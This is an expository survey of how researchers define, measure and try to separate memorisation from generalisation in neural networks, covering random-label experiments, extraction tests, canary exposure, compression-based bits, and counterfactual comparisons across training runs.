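# Separating memorisation from generalisation in neural networks, and what training-time interventions can show

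## What memorisation and generalisation are, and what it means to separate them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using a collection of examples. Generalisation is the network's performance on examples that were not in that collection. Memorisation, which is not the opposite of generalisation, is what the network does on a training example because that example was in its training data. Success on a training example counts as memorisation only to the extent that training on that example caused it. For instance, a network may label a training photograph correctly using features the photograph shares with thousands of others, in which case it would have succeeded even without training on that photograph.

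Usage in the literature is looser than this. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory definitions, and many papers that use "memorisation" to mean learning or fitting the data.

### The vocabulary of training

Training data are the examples from which a network learns. Held-out data, also called test or validation data, are comparable examples that researchers keep out of training. CIFAR-10, used in many of the early experiments, contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong (its training error) from its true risk, the probability that it gets a fresh example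 wrong. Researchers cannot compute the true risk directly, so they estimate it from the error on held-out data. The generalisation gap is the difference between training error and held-out error, and a network with a low training error and a large gap overfits.

The network passes values through layers of simple units. The units between input and output are called hidden neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The last layer produces logits, one raw score for each possible answer. An image classifier has one logit per class, and a language model has one for each token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 4, 1 and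 0 become probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If the first of the three answers above is correct, the loss is about 0.07; if the second is correct, it is about 3.1. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a little, and repeats this over many passes through the data.

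Regularisation is any addition to training that favours some solutions over others to limit overfitting. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its examples, such as cropped or brightened photographs.

### Networks that fit random labels

The older theory of generalisation relied on capacity, meaning how flexibly a family of models can fit arbitrary data. If capacity is low relative to the number of training examples, then with high probability every model in the family has a training error close to its expected error on new data from the same distribution, so a model that fits the training data well should also predict new data well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged this account with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.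 They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a class drawn at random and trained standard image classifiers on the result, with the same settings as before. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The networks fitted them almost perfectly, while their accuracy on test images stayed at chance (10% for ten classes).

| Network, without weight decay or augmentation | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
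|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels there without retuning. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2*n* + *d* weights to reproduce any labelling of *n* examples of *d* numbers each.

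The architecture, the number of weights and the training method were the same in both conditions, yet the Inception network's generalisation gap went from about 14 percentage points to about 90. An explanation of generalisation based only on these three factors would predict the same gap in both conditions. Regularisation does not supply the missing explanation. Weight decay and random cropping together raised the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Regularisers mattered more on ImageNet, where removing all of them lowered test accuracy by 18 percentage points, but the network still classified nearly 60% of test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

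The version of the experiment most relevant to separation is one in which Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with that fraction instead of jumping to chance. A single network had therefore stored the false labels and learned the pattern in the true ones during the same training run.

Theorists still disagree over how to explain this. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out why the capacity argument cannot explain it. If labels are noisy, so that even the best possible classifier errs at some rate *q*, a network with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least *q*, however much data it gets. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, holds that other long-established theory can already explain it. This theory bounds the true error by the training error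 plus a term that grows with the compressed size of the trained model and shrinks with the number of examples. The bound therefore depends on the complexity of the trained solution, not on the network's ability to fit noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that simplicity can explain generalisation, since the length of a model's description depends on the chosen encoding. Both arguments concern error averaged over many examples, so neither would show how a network arrives at a particular answer.

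### Patterns before noise

Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks can memorise a whole dataset. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks learn real and random data. They trained a small network 100 times, each time for a single pass through the data from different random starting weights. With real data, many examples came out consistently right or consistently wrong across the runs. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty, as one would expect if the network had to fit each example more or less separately.

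They then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels and followed training over time. The network learned the general pattern before it fitted the noise. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined as the network fitted the random labels.

In their third experiment, Arpit and colleagues tested whether regularisation could limit memorisation without harming generalisation. They trained networks on random labels and on real labels under many settings of several regularisers. Dropout worked best. Some settings sharply reduced how much of the random labelling a network could fit, and with dropout the best accuracy on held-out real data stayed about the same. This is promising, but the two effects appeared in different networks trained on different data. Arpit and colleagues also used "memorisation" to mean the behaviour of networks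 on noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropout reduces memorisation of ordinary examples in a network that has learned from ordinary data.

Networks that fit random labels also do more than store them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reported that the weights of these networks come to line up with the main directions of variation in the images, which explains why training on random labels can help with a later task. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that a network needs fewer presentations of each image to fit random labels when the dataset is larger. Their fitted curve implies close to 60 presentations per image for a sixteenth of CIFAR-10 and about 36 for the full dataset. A lookup table with independent entries would need the same number per image at either size. The effect appeared even when they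 replaced the photographs with random pixels, so shared visual structure cannot be the whole cause, and the mechanism is unknown.

### What a low training loss leaves open

Suppose a training document contains a short passage on the history of Wikipedia, followed by the question "Who created Wikipedia?" and its answer. *The Dynamics of Memorization in Deep Learning* (Dziugaite, Paul and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to distinguish two abilities of language models: recalling a fact from the training data, and working out an answer from the text at hand. One model might produce the name from its weights, and another might copy it from the passage. The loss on a token depends only on the probability the model gives it, so if both models give the correct token a probability of 0.98, both have a loss of 0.02 on it, however they reached the answer.

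To distinguish recall from reading, an experimenter has to change the prompt or the training data. Removing the passage from the prompt leaves recall as the only possible source of the answer. If the passage instead names a different founder, recall and reading lead to different answers. Training a second model without the documents that mention the fact also distinguishes the two, but takes more compute.

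Attri and Guth show more broadly that a perfect fit to the training data doesn't reveal whether a network has generalised. They trained 20 networks on the same random labels, from different starting weights, until the networks agreed almost completely on the training images. On unseen images the networks disagreed, and the disagreement grew as each network's confidence increased. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either set. A low held-out loss does establish generalisation, but it does not rule out memorisation alongside it, as the mixed-label experiment showed.

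### Three senses of "separate"

Current models clearly generalise. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof has roughly 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations behind the proof-checking system Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No training data could have contained the proof, because nobody had one. It remains an open question whether a model's general ability and its memorised content are separable, and researchers use "separable" in at least three senses.

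Memorisation and generalisation are separable in behaviour if a change made during or after training affects one but not the other. Such a result is called a dissociation, and the dropout experiment by Arpit and colleagues comes close to one. Showing a dissociation doesn't require knowing how the network's weights produce either ability. Both abilities may still use the same neurons, since memorisation may simply need more of them.

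A stronger claim is that memorised content sits in identifiable neurons, layers or weights, and general ability in others. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) gives an example from image classification. Networks trained on random labels with data augmentation fitted those labels only in their last layers, while the earlier layers learned features useful for telling the true classes apart. Text that a language model can repeat word for word does not seem to be stored separately in this way. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Huang and colleagues transplanted internal states between models and could not trace verbatim recall to specific weights alone. More than half of the transplants that produced memorised tokens relied only on components that serve language modelling in general. Memorisation and general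 ability are entangled when they depend on the same components.

In the third, practical sense, memorisation is separate from generalisation if someone can remove the memorised content without harming the model's other abilities. Dziugaite and colleagues pruned language models by deleting a growing share of their weights. Fact recall had dropped by 5% when about 30% of the weights were gone, while the ability to learn from text in the prompt withstood the loss of 60 to 70%. However, pruning removes wanted facts along with unwanted ones. They also examined unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it resembles one that never had certain examples. Unlearning memorised outliers did not damage performance, but unlearning typical examples could. Biderman and colleagues link the damage that unlearning often does to the kind of entanglement that Huang and colleagues found.

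Separation in one of these senses does not guarantee separation in the others. The neurons that store a memorised passage may also serve other functions, so deleting them would harm those functions even though we know where the passage is stored. Conversely, retraining any network from scratch without the passage removes it, wherever in the weights it was stored.

Different groups need the distinction for different purposes. Anyone judging a benchmark whose questions have leaked into the training data has to know how much of a score comes from recall, which is a question about the model's behaviour. Privacy raises a similar issue. Wei and colleagues describe how attackers can exploit memorisation to establish whether a record was in the training data or to extract it. In copyright disputes, it matters whether a model reproduces a protected text or has only learned from it. Developers who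 want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as instructions for making a weapon, have the hardest task, because they must do so without damaging its knowledge of ordinary chemistry.

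## How memorisation is measured

The most direct way to measure memorisation of an example is to train a second model without it and compare the two, but this is seldom practical for a large language model. Most measures therefore need only a finished model and some knowledge of its training texts. They test how readily the model produces a text it has seen, but it is hard to tell how readily it would have produced the same text without having seen it.

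### Extraction

To test for verbatim extraction, researchers split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each. They give the model the prefix and compare its continuation with the suffix. In the standard version, the model uses greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as extracted if the continuation matches the whole suffix.

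A match on a long, unusual passage is good evidence of memorisation, and the test takes little compute, but a single token can make it miss a memorised passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model with 12 billion weights. The first 36 tokens of the suffix were all the model's first choice, but the 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different token and diverged from the text. If it had picked the correct token, it would have reproduced the rest of the suffix without error.

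Chatbots and other products usually sample instead, picking each token at random according to its probability. Probabilistic extraction measures how likely sampling is to produce the exact suffix. For a suffix of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*p* = P(*t*₁ | prefix) × P(*t*₂ | prefix, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₖ | prefix, *t*₁ … *t*ₖ₋₁)

One pass of the model over the full passage gives every factor, so sampling is unnecessary. In the Pythia example, *p* was 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

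Suppose a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.01 per sample and, at one position, a wrong token is slightly more probable than the right one. Greedy decoding never produces the suffix, however often the experimenter repeats it. Sampling produces it at least once in *n* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the probability per sample. Here that is about 63% for 100 samples, and reaching 95% takes 299. A probability of 0.01 is not low for 50 tokens, since it requires an average of about 0.91 per token.

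On 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, Hayes and colleagues found a greedy extraction rate of 1.3%, while the rate with unlimited sampling levelled off at 9.04%. But the greedy rate can overstate the leakage a user would see in only a few attempts. When the criterion was near-certain extraction (99.9%), sampling needed more than 169 attempts to match the greedy rate.

Both versions count a passage with one altered comma as a failure. Near-verbatim extraction accepts any continuation within a small edit distance of the suffix, meaning the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace. Its probabilistic form adds up the probabilities of all such continuations. There are too many to add up directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token suffix in at most two positions. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction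 risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by keeping only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. Adding the probabilities of the finished continuations that are within the allowed distance gives a lower bound on the true probability.

They illustrate the method with a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, a model from Meta. The exact suffix had a probability of 0.143. The greedy continuation, which they print in their web article *How much more extraction risk do we find*, missed it only by ending in an ellipsis instead of a full stop. With up to five edits allowed, the probability was at least 0.716. They also applied all four versions of the test to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, using 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia:

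| Share of sequences extracted | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling, probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest rate is about four times the lowest, for the same model and texts. None of the four versions would detect a close paraphrase or a fact restated in other words. Failing to extract a passage also doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised it.

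### Likelihood and unseen text

An extraction test needs a cut-off, so it can miss a change that makes a passage more likely but leaves it below that cut-off. Suffix negative log-likelihood has no cut-off, which makes it well suited to comparing training methods, where the effect may be a small shift on every passage. It is −log *p*, the sum of the model's losses on the suffix tokens, and researchers often divide it by the number of tokens. For the suffix with probability 0.01, it is 4.6, or 0.09 per token.

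However, a low value may only mean that the text is easy to predict. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer* that any good model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Extraction has the same weakness because a model can output text it hasn't memorised, most obviously when the prompt contains the text and an instruction to repeat it.

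The remedy is to run the same test on unseen examples. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, define a calibrated memorisation rate as the share of seen passages that score above a threshold minus the share of comparable unseen passages that do. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cut-off and 5,000 from articles dated after it. With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the seen passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one unseen passage that the model reproduced turned out to have been in the training data.

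Short suffixes give higher raw rates but weaker evidence. When Cooper and colleagues set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of unseen passages would pass, the calibrated rate was 2.64% for 50-token suffixes and 1.06% for 10-token ones. They also examined a method that searches for a short prompt that elicits a given quotation. It worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but equally well on a remark a basketball player made years after the model's training ended.

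The gap measures memorisation only to the extent that the two sets are otherwise similar. Articles from after the cut-off mention people and events absent from the training data, which could make them harder to predict. Part of the gap would then reflect general knowledge of the earlier period rather than memorisation of particular passages. Splitting the data at random before training avoids this problem, but researchers studying a model that someone else has already trained can't do this.

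### Canaries

Carlini and colleagues avoid the matching problem by inventing the text. They insert a canary such as "The random number is 281265017" into the training data, with the digits drawn at random. After training, they rank all the numbers they might have inserted by the probability the model gives them. The canary's exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

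With a billion candidates, a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30 bits, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1 bit. Because the number inserted into the data was chosen at random, a high rank is hard to explain except by training on it.

In the experiment with this canary, Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on five megabytes of financial news, and the inserted number ranked first among the billion candidates. Greedy decoding from "The random number is" would have missed it, because the model's most probable first digit was 0. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting how to finish sentences in emails. It was trained on billions of word sequences, and a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which places it in the top thousandth of candidates. An exposure of 10 is a clear sign of memorisation, but it is far too low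 for anyone to recover the canary.

Researchers still use exposure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to secret codes added to fine-tuning data, where it can detect slight increases in likelihood that never show in generated text. Its values are comparable only between tests with the same number of candidates, since ranking first among a thousand scores about 10 bits and ranking first among a billion scores about 30. The experimenter also has to insert the canaries before training. Because a canary is deliberately unrelated to the rest of the data, exposure measures how readily a training method stores isolated random strings, not how much ordinary text the model has stored.

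### Counting memorisation in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, treat memorisation as compression. If a model gives a text a probability *p*, a suitable code can store that text in −log₂ *p* bits with the model's help, so a model that predicts a text well shortens its description. The total information a model holds about a text *x* is then H(*x*) − H(*x* | model), where H is the length of the shortest description. To divide this total, they bring in a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the kind of data in question:

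unintended memorisation = H(*x* | reference) − H(*x* | reference, model)

generalisation = total information − unintended memorisation

In practice, Morris and colleagues estimate the last term of the first formula from whichever of the two models gives *x* the higher probability. If the reference model needs 120 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 90, the trained model's unintended memorisation of the passage is 30 bits. If the trained model needed 130 bits, the figure would be zero. They give the example of a training text that states the value of 2^100. A reference model that can do the arithmetic also predicts the answer, so the trained model's success counts as generalisation.

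The split between memorisation and generalisation depends on the reference model. For ordinary text, the reference models were trained on a larger collection that included the same passages, so anything they had memorised would count as generalisation. Using a reference much stronger than the model under study also lowers the measured memorisation, because memorisation is counted only when the model predicts a passage better than the reference does.

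Random data avoid this difficulty. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens, each drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that every string carries exactly 704 bits and contains no pattern to learn. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on larger and larger sets of these strings. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. They stored small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the total amount stored stopped rising. This limit was roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

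These figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. They also depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a study of networks that generalise only long after fitting their training data, used the same approach with random labels and a different family of transformers, and measured 0.78 bits per weight. The 3.6-bit figure is therefore better read as a result for one family of models and one kind of data than as a constant for all neural networks.

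Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. Performance on unseen text got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded that capacity, a pattern known as double descent. They suggest that a model without room for each example has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns. The point at which performance improved fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately.

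Extraction can overstate memorisation or miss it entirely. Morris and colleagues found that with their largest training sets, the extraction rate on training text fell to almost exactly the rate on unseen text, and they attribute all the remaining extraction to generalisation. In other runs they could extract none of the training passages, but could still use loss to tell them from unseen passages very well (a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance).

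In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues object to the broader argument that extraction is unreliable evidence. They argue that supposedly unseen text may have near-duplicates in the training data, and that a negative result from one procedure has no bearing on a properly calibrated result from another. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Morris and colleagues measured averages over short passages that each appeared once, whereas the clearest cases of extraction involve famous texts that probably appeared many times in large models' training data.

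### Discounting what a model could predict anyway

Many models can count from 1 to 1,000 whether or not that exact sequence was in their training data. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a measure, contextual memorisation, that gives no credit for this kind of success. They train a model without a given string and note the lowest loss it ever reaches on that string. Memorisation begins when a model that does train on the string gets below this level, and its score is

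(lowest loss without the string − loss with the string) ÷ lowest loss without the string

If the lowest loss without the string is 0.5 and the loss with it is 0.2, the score is 0.6. This measure is stricter than counterfactual memorisation, which Ghosh and colleagues compute by comparing the two models at the same point in training. It also takes a lot of compute, because it requires retraining for every string. They worked mainly with artificial languages generated by known grammars, where the loss on an unseen string of the same frequency can replace the retrained model's loss.

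In one experiment, researchers tracked three strings of different frequency while training Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. By a fixed loss threshold, the model memorised the most frequent string first and the rarest last. The contextual and counterfactual measures gave the reverse order. Frequent strings share most of their grammar with other strings, so the model could already predict them well without having seen them, and it took longer to improve on those predictions. A study of which texts models memorise first could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same training run, depending on the measure.

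Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, look for a discount that needs no retraining. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because the name is a common placeholder. Their metric counts a suffix *s* as memorised after a prefix *p* only if it passes two thresholds:

P(*s* | *p*) > *m* and P(*s* | *p*) ÷ P(*s*) > *n*

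The estimate of P(*s*), the general probability of the suffix, is the suffix's average probability after many prefixes drawn at random from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an ordinary extraction test would label as memorised failed the second condition.

To check their ratio, Tiwari and colleagues trained small models with and without each of 50 passages and found a correlation of 0.71 between the ratio and counterfactual memorisation. This is encouraging for a measure that takes little compute, though 50 passages is a small sample. The definition can also misclassify text in two ways. It excludes suffixes that are likely after any prefix, but not those a model could predict from the particular prefix. For example, "51, 52, 53" is very likely after "48, 49, 50" and unlikely after a random prefix, so it would pass both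 thresholds although the model only needs to know how to count. Conversely, a licence notice that a model has learned word for word and produces in many contexts could fail the second threshold because its general probability is high.

### One model, many answers

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that the measurement procedure affects the result. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability of the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

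For Llama 3.1 70B, the average extraction rate over random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%, yet the model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book was 90.89% when a suffix needed a probability of at least 1%, 75.44% at a minimum of 10%, and 43.26% at 50%. Prefix length had an even larger effect on coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

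Longer prefixes did not make arbitrary text extractable. From a novel published after the model's training, Cooper and colleagues could extract only the copyright notice and some well-known quotations at any prefix length. They also got the model to generate a nearly complete copy of the *Harry Potter* book from the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D", so the high coverage was not just a result of feeding the model half the book. The test can't establish where the model learned a passage, because popular books are quoted all over the internet.

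These figures do not distinguish whether a text is in the weights from whether anyone could realistically get it out. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* later separated the two questions for *The Da Vinci Code*. Cooper and colleagues removed quotations from older sources from a newer book by the same author, then used its highest-scoring passage as the limit of what Llama 3.1 70B could produce without memorisation. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages with at least a 95% chance of being produced in 100,000 attempts.

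Someone designing an experiment therefore has to settle the question before choosing the measure:

| Question | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model repeat this passage when it always takes the likeliest token? | Verbatim extraction | One different token hides the rest |
| How often would users see the passage? | Probabilistic extraction | Depends on prefix length and sampling settings |
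| Would they see a slightly altered copy? | Near-verbatim extraction | Expensive, and usually only a lower bound |
| Did a change in training make seen text more likely? | Suffix negative log-likelihood | Includes general improvement in prediction |
| How much of that is specific to seen text? | Gap between seen and unseen examples | Poorly matched unseen examples |
| Does a training method store isolated secrets? | Canary exposure | May not carry over to ordinary text |
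| How many bits has the model stored? | Unintended memorisation | Depends on the reference model |
| Does the model predict a string better than it could have without it? | Contextual memorisation | Needs retraining or a close substitute |
| Is the suffix tied to this prefix? | Prior-aware metric | Can mistake reasoning for recall |

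## Training with and without an example

Most measures of memorisation estimate how well a model would have predicted a text without training on it, using unseen passages, a reference model or random prefixes. Training a second model without the text lets researchers measure this directly. If the training procedure and the rest of the data are the same, any systematic difference in how the two models handle the text comes from training on it.

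### Counterfactual memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines label memorisation for classifiers by comparing training with and without a given example. The measure is the probability that a training procedure produces a classifier that labels the example correctly, minus the same probability when that example is removed from the dataset. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the difference exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5. The network then fits the example well, although the rest of the data are a poor guide to its label. In expectation, the average of this difference over the training set equals the generalisation gap, so a network with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy has an average label memorisation of about 0.25.

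Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the definition to text. For an example *x*,

counterfactual memorisation of *x* = E[performance on *x* | trained with *x*] − E[performance on *x* | trained without *x*]

Here E is the average over many training runs, which differ in their random starting weights and their other training examples. The experimenter chooses the measure of performance. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues used the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones.

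Suppose that models give a well-known proverb an average probability of 0.92 when their training data include a certain document that quotes it, and 0.90 when they don't. The counterfactual memorisation of the proverb in that document is the difference, 0.02. If a phone number has a probability of 0.80 with its document and 0.00 without, its score is 0.80. An extraction test would rank the two strings in the opposite order, because the models produce the proverb more readily. The proverb can have a low score even if the models have stored it, because they have probably learned it from other documents and this one made little difference.

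The score also depends on the scale. Some studies use log-probabilities, which require replacing the phone number's 0.00 with the very small probability it stands for. If that probability is one in ten million, the score is about 15.9. Another phone number, whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a hundred thousand, would score 9.2 on the log scale and almost exactly zero on the probability scale. The log scale shows that training had an effect, while the probability scale more closely reflects the risk that someone will see the phone number.

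### Estimating it with random subsets

Removing one example at a time is impractical. Training is random, so a single pair of models that differ in one example mostly reveals how much any two runs differ. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that estimating the score of each of *n* examples with a standard deviation of *σ* takes on the order of *n*/*σ*² training runs. For 50,000 examples and a standard deviation of 0.1, that is five million. Their alternative uses every model to estimate the score of every example:

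1. Draw many random subsets of the dataset, all of the same size.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each example, divide the models into those that trained on it and those that did not.
4. Subtract the average performance of the models without the example from that of the models with it.

If *t* is the number of models and *p* is the share of the data that each subset includes or leaves out, whichever is smaller, the expected squared error of each estimate is at most

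1/(*pt*) + 1/((1 − *p*)*t*) + e^(−*pt*/16)/2

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a subset containing 70% of the training data. By the formula, the typical error is at most about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.049 for ImageNet. An error that large would hardly affect the phone number's score of 0.80, but it could hide the proverb's 0.02 entirely. Larger subsets come closer to measuring the effect of removing one example from the full dataset, but they leave fewer models trained without it.

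As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained a network once on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This failed completely to detect memorised examples. They conclude that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, unlike in the networks described above that fitted random labels with data augmentation.

For text, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections, and each model saw a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. To check that 400 models were enough, they ranked the documents using separate groups of models and compared the rankings. The rankings differed when the groups were small, but with 96 models per group their agreement was levelling off near its maximum.

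In the news collection, a report printed entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, and formulaic notices about stock options scored about 0.04. Some badly formatted documents also scored low, because even the models that trained on them predicted them poorly. A low score can mean either that models predicted the example well without training on it or that they failed to learn it, so the two averages are worth reporting alongside their difference. The models were small, with about 112 million weights, and trained on their data 60 times, far more often than large language models usually do, so the scores are a poor guide to how much a large model memorises.

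### What the difference identifies

The comparison shows how an example affects a model's behaviour, but not where the model stores the content. Two networks could both score 0.80 on the phone number even if one stored it in a few neurons and the other spread it across weights also used for ordinary text. The comparison also doesn't show whether someone could remove the number from a finished model without harming its other abilities, because the models trained without the number never contained it. Feldman and Zhang later removed many memorised examples at once to study accuracy on unseen images, but this also relied on retraining.

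The score also describes a training procedure rather than a particular model, because it averages over runs. Biderman and colleagues distinguish the effect an example would have if someone reshuffled the data and retrained from the effect it had on one existing model. The two can differ because examples that come late in training have more influence on the final model. A developer worried about a model already in use needs to know the effect on that model.

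### Comparisons that need fewer models

Most researchers cannot afford to train hundreds of copies of a large language model. Several designs require training only two models, one or none, but they rely on extra assumptions or give less detailed results.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. They split the dataset randomly in half and train one model on each half with the same settings. To score a text from the first half, they subtract the second model's log-probability from the first model's and average the difference over the tokens of interest, such as those in a patient's identifier. Anything both models learn, such as the usual format of an address, raises both log-probabilities and largely cancels out.

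In expectation, this score equals counterfactual memorisation for subsets of half the data. A single pair of models gives a noisy estimate for any one text because the estimate depends on one split and two training runs. Averages over many texts are more reliable. The equality also requires both models to be trained the same way, so the score no longer estimates counterfactual memorisation once Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use it as a penalty while training one of them.

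In one experiment, they varied how much a model could learn without memorising. They generated job applications, each with a number that a hidden rule computed from details in the text. The rule ranged from a small lookup table to a complicated formula. After training, they tested whether the model still favoured the correct number when given only the applicant's name and ID. The model learned the easiest rule within a few passes through the data, and at the point of lowest held-out loss it had memorised almost nothing, as judged by several scores, including the two-model one. It never learned the harder rules and instead linked each number to its applicant. The amount memorised therefore depended on whether the model could learn the rule.

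#### Inserting texts at random

An experimenter who controls the training data can learn a good deal from a single model by choosing at random which texts to include. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions inserted. They randomly assigned each of these texts a number of copies between 0 and 256. To make the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset and did not lower performance on general tests.

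Because the assignment was random, texts inserted 16 times differ systematically from texts never inserted only in how often the model trained on them. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the effect of 16 copies, but it doesn't give a reliable score for any single text. The comparison assumes that inserted texts don't affect one another. To check this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained three more models, each with insertions from only one area (copyright, privacy or benchmarks), and the results matched those of the model with all three.

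If training on some of a benchmark's questions taught a model the general skill, the model should also do better on the questions that were left out. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on inserted questions from three benchmarks: PopQA, which tests factual knowledge, and HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. On the questions left out, these models generally did no better than their partners, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings. They did worse on the left-out questions from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. This is mostly a one-way dissociation, in which the insertions improved performance on seen questions but not on unseen ones. A larger set of practice questions might have taught the skill.

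Memorisation also depended on how much other data the models were trained on and when the inserted texts appeared. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. In separate runs, a model trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training no longer showed memorisation of them at the end. Including them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than including them throughout.

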